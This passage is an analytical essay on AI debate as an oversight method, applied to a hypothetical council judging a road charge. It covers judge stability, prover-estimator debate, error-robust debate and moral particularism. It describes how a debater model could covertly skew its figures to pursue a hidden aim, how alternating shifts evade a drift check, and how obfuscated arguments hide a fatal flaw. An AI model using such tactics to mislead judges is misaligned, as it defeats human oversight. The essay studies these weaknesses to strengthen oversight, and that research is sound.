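The design may exaggerate this effect. The first speaker had chosen its side, often the one that suited the fictional judge, and the second speaker got the other. The second speaker may therefore have defended what the models believed more often than the first did, and the same study found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. The researchers reversed which model opened, but this did not guarantee that each side of the question went first equally often. They also ran debates with simultaneous statements, in which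 every model argued both sides and the judge read the arguments in both orders.

The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates in either format, but in only 77.7% of repeated sessions with a single adviser. The lowest possible score is 50%, since one side always gets at least half the verdicts. The averages are well above the 2/3 threshold, but many questions could still fall below it. In debates with simultaneous statements, no question received the same verdict every time.

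All of these are results for one AI judge, and the models are now several generations old. People might be steadier or less steady.

### Winning a debate with another aim

A debate can change a judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is stable. Suppose Alice is right that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants people to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove the danger with evidence that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is correct and every statement is accurate, but the judge may start the next debate with a lower opinion of the maintenance department.

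This example comes from Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026). *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies how much a debater can reveal about a side issue without risking its chance of winning. It analyses the protocol with probabilities. Alice estimates each probability honestly, then adds a tiny amount, Δ, if the side claim is true, or subtracts it if the claim is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), Bob almost never has grounds to stop the game, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that M returns yes.

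A shift this small reveals almost nothing at any one step, but it pushes every step in the same direction. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it levels off. When d is 150, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Alice needs several million steps to reveal much. When d is 6, the limit is 1/96 and about ten thousand steps are enough. Loosening the accuracy requirement to make the survey affordable therefore makes it easier for Alice to pursue a second aim.

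She doesn't even have to skew her figures. In another of their examples, a program searches a list for a marked entry, and any marked entry is a correct answer. If the program looks in one half of the list slightly more often when the side claim is true, its choice of answer carries information about that claim, even though every answer is correct.

The theorem concerns information in the transcript. It does not show that a reader would notice the signal or change their mind, and the paper has no experiment with human judges. Holland and colleagues mention distorting a judge's beliefs as an alternative aim to study, but don't analyse it. Such distortion would be the greater worry for the council. If the same people judge many debates, a series of correct verdicts could gradually change how they answer the next question, and the oracle model assumes this never happens.

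As a partial remedy, the paper also lets Bob object that Alice's figures have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, even if none is far enough off to challenge alone. The judge then surveys people about all W steps and adds up the differences. This check detects shifts of about 1/(d√W). An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when the answer is yes, while one who shifts her figures by that much or more wins less than 1% of the time.

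To catch a shift of 1/(16d), the upper limit of the range in which Alice was safe before, the check's window has to cover 256 steps. By the paper's formula, that takes about 11 billion human answers when d is 150. A longer window would catch smaller shifts, but a window over the whole debate would have the judge survey people about every step, which debate is supposed to avoid. The check also detects only a steady drift. If Alice raised her figures at odd steps and lowered them at even ones, the differences would cancel out, but someone who knew the pattern could still read the signal. The check also doesn't address the bridge case, where Alice chooses between accurate arguments. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied but does not make transcripts free of hidden information.

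### Measuring stability

A council could test whether its judges are stable enough without knowing the right answer to any ethical question. It would change something that should make no difference and see whether the judges' answers change.

| What the council compares | What it would see if judges are stable |
|---|---|
| New samples of residents in different weeks, with different wordings | The same share of yeses |
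| Residents who see only the question, and residents who also read the debate | The same share of yeses |
| Debates with the same sides in the opposite speaking order | The same verdicts |
| Judges' opinions after each statement | Few changes of side by the end |
| Residents' answers on unrelated topics before and after they judge debates | The same answers |
| Several panels of 100 residents | No more variation than chance produces |

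How closely two results must match to count as "the same" depends on d. When d is 6, Alice's figure may be off by about four points, and comparing two groups to that accuracy takes about 1,100 people in each. When d is 150, it takes about 690,000 in each. If 52% of residents agree, the number of yeses per panel will range from about 42 to 62 by chance alone. If some panels have 30 yeses and others have 70, their members are probably influencing each other or reacting to the same event.

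Residents who have read the debate may answer differently from those who haven't because it told them something relevant, which would not be a fault. The council could add that information to the question and repeat the comparison with new people. If the difference disappears, the information explains it; otherwise, something else in the debate, perhaps its style or order, is changing the answers. Carol would pass all of these tests because her answer about cleaners never changes.

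The council should also measure how sensitive M is to small changes in the share of yeses for each question, which takes no further surveys. Once it has those shares, it can simulate M thousands of times, then move every share by one percentage point and simulate M again. If the result barely moves and lies above 2/3 or below 1/3, the variation in people's answers is not a serious obstacle. Under the rule that every group must pass, the chance of "fair" could fall from 100% to 22%, and the council would know before holding any debate that the problem was how it had combined the answers.

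## Whether ethical reasoning divides into steps a judge can check

The council's procedure combines the judge's answers to 400 small questions into a verdict. Even when the judge answers consistently, the oracle theorems apply only if someone can write such a procedure, with steps small enough for the judge to assess one at a time. Counting primes can be divided this way because the count for a range is the sum of the counts for its halves. It is less clear that a judgement about fairness can be divided this way.

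### Considerations that add up

Most judgements rest on several pieces of evidence, but a debate explores only one. To get round this, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they are disputing a single piece. They say this works "perfectly" when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not give the right outcome in general.

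Suppose the council is thinking of charging drivers by the mile, which would require cameras that record each car's route. It scores the change on four criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, and adopts the scheme if the total is above zero. Alice argues for adoption and gives these figures:

| Criterion | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less congestion | +6 | 3 | +18 |
| Cleaner air | +4 | 2 | +8 |
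| Running costs | −5 | 2 | −10 |
| Loss of privacy | −3 | 4 | −12 |
| Total | | | +4 |

Bob accepts everything except the weight on privacy, which he thinks should be 6. The total would then be −2. The judge only has to decide whether a point of privacy is worth a third more than a point of congestion, as Alice's weights imply, or twice as much, as Bob's do, and doesn't have to consider exhaust fumes or camera contracts.

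The dispute can shrink this far because each row contributes the same amount whatever the other rows contain. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one row must be wrong on its own. The method needs a small change when a case rests on several points that are unconvincing alone, because Bob should not win merely by showing that one of them is uncertain. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

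### Considerations that change one another

An overriding right is no harder for this kind of debate than a sum. Suppose that residents have a right not to be tracked without their consent, and that no total can outweigh it. The procedure then needs only one extra step, which checks for a violation and rejects the scheme if it finds one. Bob names that step instead of a weight, and the judge answers one question about it.

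The difficulty begins when one consideration changes the force of another. Suppose drivers can choose to be tracked in return for a discount. Someone who freely agrees may lose nothing that matters, so privacy should get less weight. But if the discount is so large that cleaners cannot afford to refuse it, their agreement means less, and privacy should get more weight again. The right weight depends on whether people consented, and how much their consent counts depends on the discount and their incomes. Nobody can say whether Alice's 4 or Bob's 6 is correct without knowing the rest of the case.

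The council could write down a separate weight for every combination of circumstances. With ten circumstances that either hold or don't, it would need 1,024 weights, and with twenty, more than a million. Instead of writing them all down in advance, it could ask the judge only for the weight that a particular debate reaches, but the judge would then have to consider all twenty circumstances at once.

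### The particularist objection

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral reasons in general behave like this. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a set of general principles. A feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may not matter in another, or may even count against it. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if they stole the book from a library.

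If Dancy is right, the judge may be unable to assess step 6,180 from the question, the 10% and the night bus alone. The cleaners might have accepted lower pay years ago in exchange for free parking, and that fact could change what a fair charge would be. Any entry in the transcript might matter in this way, so the judge would have to see all of them. At half a minute for each of 10,000 entries, reading the case would take more than 80 hours, and the debate would save almost no time over giving the judge the whole case directly. The theorem would still hold, but the judge's work grows with the length of the leaf question (the question, meant to be small, that the judge answers at the end), which would now be as long as the original problem.

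Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this limit does no harm, since an amateur can judge a game of Go one move at a time, but they suspect that real people would make more mistakes. Particularism gives a further reason to doubt that a judge could check ethical arguments this way. On Dancy's view, nothing settles in advance which facts bear on a moral judgement, whereas the rules of Go settle which facts bear on whether a move is legal.

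*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* responds to the objection that some reasoning has no checkable steps. It appeals to the extended Church-Turing thesis, which says that a simple computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, a person should need at most polynomially more steps than the system to reach the same result. The post acknowledges that this could still be far too many. The argument has another weakness for ethics, because the small steps it implies in Dan's judgement of a whole case might be events in his neurons, and someone who checked one of them would learn nothing about fairness.

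Debate can also help establish how much context the judge needs. Alice could present step 6,180 with the few facts she considers relevant, and Bob could add any fact he thinks would change the judge's answer. The short version is good enough if no addition would change the judge's answer. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar device in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people. Each round includes the question of which answer is better given all the smaller answers so far, which lets a debater object that the smaller answers are misleading together even if each is accurate.

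Under this rule, particularism threatens the saving only when many facts matter together. A large discount may look generous and low incomes irrelevant until the judge hears about both, but Bob can name both facts in one short statement. If twenty facts change the answer only in combination, he has to name all twenty, and the judge ends up reading most of the case.

### Comparing whole sets of beliefs

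The best reply to the particularist starts from reflective equilibrium, the standard Irving and Askell had in mind for human values. In the account John Rawls made famous, people begin with judgements about particular cases and some general principles. Where these conflict, they revise whichever they are less sure of, until everything fits together. Principles can have exceptions, and judgements about whole cases are among the starting points. Although the standard applies to a complete set of beliefs, a debate about it can be very short.

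Thagard and Verbeurgt (1998), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, defined fit precisely. Two beliefs that support each other form a constraint, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two beliefs that conflict also form a constraint, which a person satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Every constraint has a weight, and the most coherent way to divide beliefs into accepted and rejected ones satisfies the greatest total weight. Accepting a belief that is plausible by itself, such as an observation, can add extra weight to the total.

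Take four beliefs about the flat £10 charge:

- *Equal:* everyone who drives in should pay the same.
- *Fair:* the flat charge is fair.
- *Harsh:* the charge is too harsh on night cleaners.
- *Means:* people should pay according to what they can afford.

Suppose the judge assigns these points:

| What earns the points | Points |
|---|---|
| *Equal* and *Fair* support each other: accept both or neither | 2 |
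| *Fair* and *Harsh* conflict: accept exactly one | 4 |
| *Harsh* and *Means* support each other: accept both or neither | 3 |
| Accept *Harsh* | 3 |
| Accept *Means* | 2 |
| Accept *Equal* | 1 |

Someone who accepts only *Equal* and *Fair* scores 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10. Someone who accepts only *Harsh* and *Means* scores 2 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 14, the highest score among the 16 possible sets. A person who starts from *Equal* and *Fair* and reconsiders one belief at a time will never reach 14, because changing any single belief lowers the score to 9 or less. They have to change at least two at once. If they accept *Harsh* and *Means* together, the score rises to 11, and they can then drop *Fair* and then *Equal*, raising it to 13 and then 14.

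A debate finds the better set in two moves. Alice submits a set, Bob tries to submit one with a higher score, and the judge adds up both. If Alice opens with *Equal* and *Fair*, Bob replies with *Harsh* and *Means* and wins. If she opens with *Harsh* and *Means*, he has no winning reply. The claim "this set is the most coherent" therefore has the form

∃x ∀y score(x) ≥ score(y),

the same form as the claim that no destination beats Alaska.

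The saving grows quickly with the number of beliefs. Fifty beliefs have about 10¹⁵ possible sets, but the judge still looks at only two and has at most 1,225 pairs of beliefs to check. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the most coherent set is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a fast method that always works. A lone adviser could submit a set and the judge could check its score, but couldn't tell whether another set scored higher. Irving and colleagues note a similar advantage over amplification, a related method in which a person splits a question into subquestions for AI systems to answer. Debate needs two moves to find the best of many options, while amplification needs levels that grow in number with the logarithm of the number of options, or about 50 levels here.

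The ∃∀ formula assumes that the debaters can find the best set if it exists. If neither can, the debate returns the most coherent set that either finds, which may still be better than what the judge would have found alone.

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a formal model closer to Rawls's description. A position consists of a set of commitments and a theory. It scores higher the more of the commitments the theory accounts for, the more systematic the theory is, and the closer the commitments stay to the person's initial ones. The person alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for the current theory. Debaters could compare two positions by this measure too, if the judge can work out what each one scores.

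In either model, the judge has to supply the points or an equivalent. If Carol judges, she gives no points for accepting *Harsh* or *Means*, because she gives no weight to the interests of cleaners. The set in which the charge is fair still scores 10, while the set Dan would choose falls to 9. People also have to decide which beliefs to include, and how much to weigh a theory's simplicity against staying close to their initial beliefs. A debate about which set scores highest can't settle these choices.

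The strength of a conflict between two beliefs also depends on the circumstances, as the particularist can point out, but small errors in the points may not matter. With the original points, every set that includes *Fair* scores 11 or less, so the verdict that the charge is unfair would not change if the comparison shifted by two points. Comparing whole sets therefore gives debate a way to handle moral reasoning that has no exceptionless principles, so long as the judge can say roughly how well any two beliefs fit.

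### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the examples so far, an honest Bob could always find the wrong entry or a better set, but in other debates he may know that Alice is wrong and still be unable to find her error. For example, a quick test can show that a huge number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. If Alice says it is prime, she can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but they would have to factor the number to know which.

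Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem because Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob can check them all. But the argument may become impossibly long. Suppose an AI system reasons in 10,000 steps, each of which stands for 10,000 steps that a person could check. A full transcript would have 100 million entries. Alice could cut this to 20,000 by writing out only her own 10,000 steps and then expanding the one that Bob challenges, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this fails if Bob doesn't know which step to challenge.

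Barnes and Christiano ran into this when people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In their recipe, Alice defends a false claim F by picking another claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserting both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false (a logician counts "if A, then F" as false only when A is true and F is not). A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to attack.

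In the council's case, F might be "no group will be worse off", and A might be "most night workers will switch to the bus". Alice can defend each half the same way, with a new uncertain claim, and then each quarter. After ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false, so Bob has about a 0.1% chance of finding it if he picks one at random.

A judge cannot reject every long argument in which each step has to be right, because honest arguments can also take this form. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about the physics problems, the arguments reached 20 or 30 claims with much still unexpanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says the chance of a flaw is small enough to ignore, the other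 says it isn't, and almost every step the judge checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. One reason is that experts often know things from having seen many examples, and the step-by-step argument a layperson could follow looks nothing like how the expert reached the answer. Some moral knowledge may be similar. An experienced hospice nurse may see that a treatment plan is cruel without being able to say which line of the written case for it is mistaken. A debater trained on many human judgements might likewise be right about the verdict but unable to find the flaw in a long argument against it.

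### Letting Bob be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Alice the role of prover, who breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob the role of estimator, who says how likely each one is to be true. In simplified form, a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
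2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also names a few subclaims that together should settle the claim it refers to.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. If Bob's new figures imply a different probability for the larger claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she named, and loses when it is in the opposite direction.
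5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the lowest level, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new figures.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start to the extent that Bob agrees with her answer. The game is again zero-sum.

Against the argument with 1,024 pieces, Bob can say that F is certainly false and that exactly one of Alice's first two claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing. By the tenth level, he gives each piece a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't predict whether the judge's answer will be higher or lower than his estimate, and on average she gains nothing at any level.

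Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her expected reward for wrong answers close to zero and needs only a limited multiple of the computation hers does. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate. It also requires Alice's arguments to have few subclaims at each level, because the multiple grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. With 12 subclaims, it is about 69 billion.

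### Arguments that depend on every step

The same tactic can defeat a true argument. Suppose the charge is fair only if all 12 groups can accept it, and they all can. Bob dishonestly claims that exactly one group cannot, and that each group is equally likely to be the one. His claim implies that the charge is certainly unfair, but the probability he gives for each group is off by only 1/12, so Alice has little to gain by challenging any one of them.

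To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability, a stricter relative of the Lipschitz condition on the council's procedure. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε. The errors may be linked in any way, as they are in Bob's figures. (An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

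If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable throughout, her expected reward in a debate with d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. The following figures are for a question that splits 12 ways at each of three levels, which gives 1,728 leaf questions. A tie counts as no.

| How the subclaims settle the claim above them | Errors that reverse it | ρ | ρ³ |
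|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with all 12 in favour | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Majority, with 8 in favour | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Majority, with 7 in favour | 1 | 7 | 343 |
| All 12 must hold, and all do | 1 | 12 | 1,728 |

The second row matches an example in the paper, in which two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. In the last row, stability saves no work, because the number of debates equals the number of leaf questions.

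Finely balanced moral questions tend towards the bottom of the table. The mileage scheme led by only 4 points. If Alice had overstated the case for it by more than 4 points in any one of the four rows, the correct total would be below zero, so ρ is 4 for an argument with only four subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement by saying that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. This defence is persuasive when considerations can be added together, because two options with nearly equal totals are then nearly equally good, and a council that picks the wrong one loses little.

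The defence is weaker for rights. Whether a scheme violates anyone's rights can depend on a single group out of many, and a mistake about that group may be serious. Alice needs only one clear case to show that the charge violates a right, but she must cover every group to show that it violates nobody's rights, and that argument becomes as unstable as the one in the last row of the table. A council that used this protocol could therefore learn that a policy was unacceptable much more easily than that it was acceptable to everyone.

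If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol tends to give her a low reward, even when she is right. Developers could notice this because her average reward would stay below the level the theorem predicts for successful training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems fall into one of two classes. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend on every step, but a computer can check the steps. Others, such as much of empirical science, rest on many pieces of noisy evidence and suit prover-estimator debate. A rule that no group's rights may be violated fits neither class well, because one false step can reverse the verdict and no program can check whether a particular burden violates a right.

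### How much a short debate can reveal

Kovařík and Carey ask how close a debate gets to the truth when the judge can hear only a limited number of considerations. The earlier example of a tax with ten conditions came from their model, which they call feature debate. The model represents the world as a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and each question is about the value of some function f of those features. If w is the actual world, the true answer is f(w), and an answer a is wrong by |f(w) − a|. In each round, each debater reveals one feature.

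Their most encouraging result applies when each fact bears on the answer independently of the others. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. As a result, each debater reveals the strongest facts for their own side first, and the order in which the debaters speak does not affect the outcome.

A debate can be too short to reach the right result. Suppose eight facts each double the odds that a policy will do more good than harm, and one fact cuts the odds to a tenth. A judge who starts from even odds and hears all nine facts would end at 256 to 10, or about 96%. If each side presents one fact per round, the odds after the first round are 2 to 10, or about 17%, and they don't favour the policy until the fourth round, when they reach 16 to 10. A short debate therefore favours a side with one strong point over a side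 with many weaker ones, which could matter for policies that bring small benefits to many people and a large harm to a few. A judge who knows how many facts matter can allow for this. Since debaters lead with their best points, none of a side's remaining facts is stronger than the last one it presented, and the judge can stop once the remaining facts could no longer change the result.

Debaters can also use up the limited number of statements the judge will hear. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a debater reveals an unlikely problem that ruins the opponent's case unless an equally unlikely fact repairs it. Bob might point out that an old law forbids the charge, and Alice would have to use a statement to explain that Parliament had repealed it. Some problems take several statements to explain away, and an honest debater may run out of statements before reaching the points that matter.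 But if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it, the debate in their model gets close to the truth long before the judge has heard everything.

The worst case is a question on which no fact is informative without all the others. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features hold, and each is equally likely to hold or not. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until every feature has been revealed, so the debaters' best answer is also 50% unless one of them can reveal every feature alone. Two debaters solved this parity problem earlier by repeatedly halving the range in dispute, but that method relied on claims about whole ranges, which feature debate does not allow.

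Halving works for parity because each half has its own parity, whatever the other half contains. A moral case may not divide this way. If the facts about consent are in one half and the loss of privacy is in the other, Alice cannot state how much the loss of privacy matters without knowing the facts about consent. She could give a separate figure for each possible set of those facts, and Bob could challenge any of them. That takes two figures if one yes-or-no fact in the first half affects the second, and 1,024 if ten do. Whether debate can shorten an ethical argument therefore depends on whether people can divide it into parts where few considerations in one part change how much those in the other matter.

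## What counts as an error when there is no answer key

Many people would say that Carol is mistaken about the night cleaners. She can be mistaken only if something other than her own answer determines what is correct.

Debate theorists have mostly assumed that judges make mistakes, and have looked for ways to limit the effects of those mistakes. The most developed proposal doesn't require anyone to know which answers are wrong. It does require a limit on how many are wrong, and it is hard to say what that number would mean for moral questions.

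### Belief bias and the threshold of judge quality

Irving and colleagues discussed this problem in 2018 as belief bias, the tendency to judge arguments by their conclusions. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge believes. Bob may have a sound reply, but a debate follows a single line of argument, and his reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Alice does not need to dispute those premises, because Bob loses if the judge does not believe them.

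They answer that the PSPACE result points to "some threshold of judge performance". Above that threshold, only the ability of the AI systems limits what debate can do in practice, so the question is whether people are above it. The idea is plausible because the judge in the proofs does little. For instance, a cleverer judge would not make the verdict in the prime-counting debate more accurate.

The threshold cannot be average accuracy, since a single mistake about the number 9 let a false count through. It has to depend on whether debaters can steer the debate to questions the judge gets wrong. Measuring performance also requires a standard of correctness. Kovařík and Carey propose measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer, which presupposes a truth that does not depend on the judge. Nobody can say whether Carol is above the threshold without first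 deciding whether the interests of cleaners count.

Belief bias is easier to detect because logic provides an answer key. The argument "Every unfair charge is unpopular; this charge is unpopular; so this charge is unfair" is invalid because fair charges can be unpopular too. A resident who accepts it because they dislike the charge has made an error that anyone can demonstrate. Irving and colleagues cite several findings on what affects such errors. People scored higher on science tests when instructions directed them towards knowledge instead of belief. Two studies found that time pressure influenced belief bias, and a third did not. Another found, surprisingly, that strong negative emotions reduced it. Judges might also improve with teaching or practice.

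None of this would help with Carol. She reasons that a charge is acceptable if it harms nobody whose interests count, that cleaners' interests don't count, and that the charge is therefore acceptable for them. The argument is valid. Most people object to one of its premises, but a test of logic does not examine premises.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Seven years later, Irving returned to the subject at UK AISI, after both its safety case sketch and a research agenda from the AI company Anthropic had identified systematic human error as a weak point of debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from the oracle theorems' assumption that the procedure M would give a safe answer if people ran it in full. If the judge is systematically wrong about something, M has to use different questions to avoid the mistake. This is a demanding requirement,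 and developers are more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if human answers contained no errors, or perhaps only random ones.

They could then assume a limit on the errors and change the debate so that it is safe whenever the limit holds. Irving's candidate is this:

*The judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.*

Errors are weighted by each question's probability under the distribution, so a mistake on a common question counts more toward ε than a mistake on a rare one. The assumption doesn't specify which questions judges get wrong. If developers know that judges are bad at a certain kind of question, they need another way to correct for that weakness.

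In the new debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. When the judge answers one of these questions, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes. Nobody knows where the judge's real errors are, so the debate lets Bob place errors where they most damage Alice's case. If she still wins, her argument would also hold despite the judge's real errors, wherever they are. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

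Suppose there are a million possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 0.001. Then Bob may overwrite 1,000 answers. If Alice's case for the charge depends on 12 leaf answers, he can overwrite all of them and win, however she combines them. The council asks the judge only 400 questions in its entire procedure, so Bob could overwrite all of those answers too.

Alice therefore needs an argument that draws on far more answers. Bob can reverse 1,000 answers, so if a majority of 3,000 leaf answers decides her claim, she wins only if more than 2,500 originally favoured her. If her claim requires all 3,000 to be yes, Bob can defeat it by reversing one.

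Suppose 500 of the million questions concern cleaners, and Carol is wrong about all 500 and right about everything else. Her error rate is 0.05%, so she satisfies the assumption. In the original oracle protocol, a debate she judged returned "fair". Under the new rule, Bob overwrites her answer at step 6,180 and "fair" loses. The rule gives the cleaners some protection against their judge without anyone having to identify her as prejudiced.

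The drawback is that Bob can do the same to Dan. He can defeat the case for any policy, even a perfectly fair one, if that case rests on 1,000 answers or fewer. He could also defeat the claim that the charge is *unfair* by overwriting Dan's "no" about the cleaners. A loss for Alice therefore shows only that she had no robust argument. The council would have to hold a second debate on the opposite claim, and if Alice lost that one too, the question would stay open.

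Bob's power may not be excessive, even though the judge's real errors stay in one place, because trained debaters look for questions on which the judge will side with them, whether the judge's answer is right or wrong. If they instead picked 12 leaf questions at random from a million, 1,000 of which the judge answers wrongly, the chance of hitting at least one wrong answer would be about 1.2%.

### Which questions the fraction counts

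The example made every question equally likely. With other choices of μ, the same ε gives Bob a different amount of power over the same 12 answers:

| How likely μ makes each of the 12 questions | Answers Bob may overwrite | What Alice needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, like every other question | All 12 | A different argument |
| 0.0005, with the rest spread over other questions | 2 | A majority that survives two reversals |
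| About 0.083, because debates always end on one of the 12 | None | The judge's agreement |

The assumption about the judge becomes stricter as Bob's power shrinks. In the last row, a single wrong answer has a probability of 0.083, far more than ε allows, so the judge must answer all 12 questions correctly. If one of them concerns cleaners, Carol's same answers satisfy the assumption in the first row but violate it in the last.

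Irving distinguishes two candidates for the distribution μ. A natural distribution might contain the questions people normally get, while the induced distribution contains the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. These can differ greatly because debaters might concentrate on strange questions, nearly all of them from the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then provide no safety. Developers can observe the induced distribution in the behaviour of trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. Either way, the limit on errors remains an assumption.

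Both candidate distributions are problematic for moral questions. The moral questions people usually face concern promises, quarrels and favours, and answering those well is weak evidence that someone can judge how much a charge may take from a night worker's pay. Debates about policy would tend to end on the questions where people are least sure or most divided, and a very low error rate is hardest to believe there. The induced distribution would also shift once developers adopted it, because debaters would adjust to the answers Bob could now overwrite. Developers would have to find a distribution that stayed the same after debaters trained under it.

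Even with μ settled, Bob cannot write out his set in full, because it has to cover every question a debate might reach. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, the earlier device of questioning separate copies of a debater:

1. The debaters receive the question.
2. Developers save a snapshot of Bob at that moment, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. To find out whether a leaf question belongs to Bob's set, they ask Cliff. They reset him after each answer, so that he cannot adapt to what he has already heard.
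4. They put random questions from μ to Cliff, to check that he rejects no more than a fraction ε.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob supplies the answer to any leaf question that Cliff rejects.

Alice and Bob know what Cliff will reject because they both continue from his state. The fourth step takes little effort because it uses no human time. In 100,000 samples, a Cliff with a rejection rate at the limit of 0.001 would reject about 100 questions, and one with twice that rate would reject about 200.

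The difficulty is that Cliff has to work out which answers to attack before the debate begins. Irving suggests that developers might build Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds, but does not see how to do it. The judge can face the same question in different branches of an argument, so developers cannot simply give each branch its own share of ε.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, asked in a comment on the proposal how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but Dai pointed out that many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare the human answers with.

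Dai also offered an analogy, while doubting how relevant it was. In it, the judge is a halting oracle, a black box that correctly reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The oracle is extremely useful because no computer program can do this in general. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, with all programs equally likely under μ, and Alice cannot prove the answer herself. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so the allowance for errors lets Bob overwrite all of them. Alice is left with what she could have proved alone, so the oracle is useless to her even though its original answers were all correct.

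In one way, the analogy makes moral questions look easier for Alice than they are. She can sometimes show that a program stops by running it, without using an oracle. But showing that a charge is acceptable for cleaners always requires somebody's moral judgement, so she can't do it if Bob can overwrite every relevant judgement.

In another way it may be too harsh, because judgements about different cases support one another. Alice could compare the charge with thousands of others that people have already considered, such as parking fees for nurses or train fares for bakers. Her argument would be robust if she had 3,000 comparisons and more than 2,500 of them favoured her. But each comparison has to be relevant to the cleaners. If all 3,000 depend on the judge's answer to one question, such as whether a parking fee is the same kind of burden as a road charge, Bob can defeat the argument by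 overwriting that one answer. A robust moral argument would therefore need many separate lines of reasoning that support its conclusion.

### Comparing the judge with better-resourced judgement

Irving's first reply to Dai was that spending more can sometimes produce more accurate answers, for instance from teams with more expertise and time. If developers also know μ, which he admits is hard to know, they can learn something about ε by comparing ordinary judges with such a team.

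How much developers learn depends on how often the team is wrong. Suppose the ordinary judges disagree with the team on a fraction d of yes-or-no questions drawn from μ, and the team is wrong on a fraction s. The judges' own error rate then lies between |s − d| and s + d, so d is a good estimate of that rate if s is close to zero. In mathematics, developers can bring s close to zero by having a computer check the team's proofs. To check an answer about the night bus, they can wait and see whether it runs.

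Suppose that the team and the judges share a moral blind spot that affects 5% of the questions, and otherwise disagree on only 0.05%. Comparing their answers would give an estimated ε of 0.0005, but the true error rate would be between 4.95% and 5.05%, about a hundred times higher. More time and expertise might not expose such an error. Aristotle had both and still defended slavery, and a panel of his most learned contemporaries might have told the council that ordinary judges made few errors.

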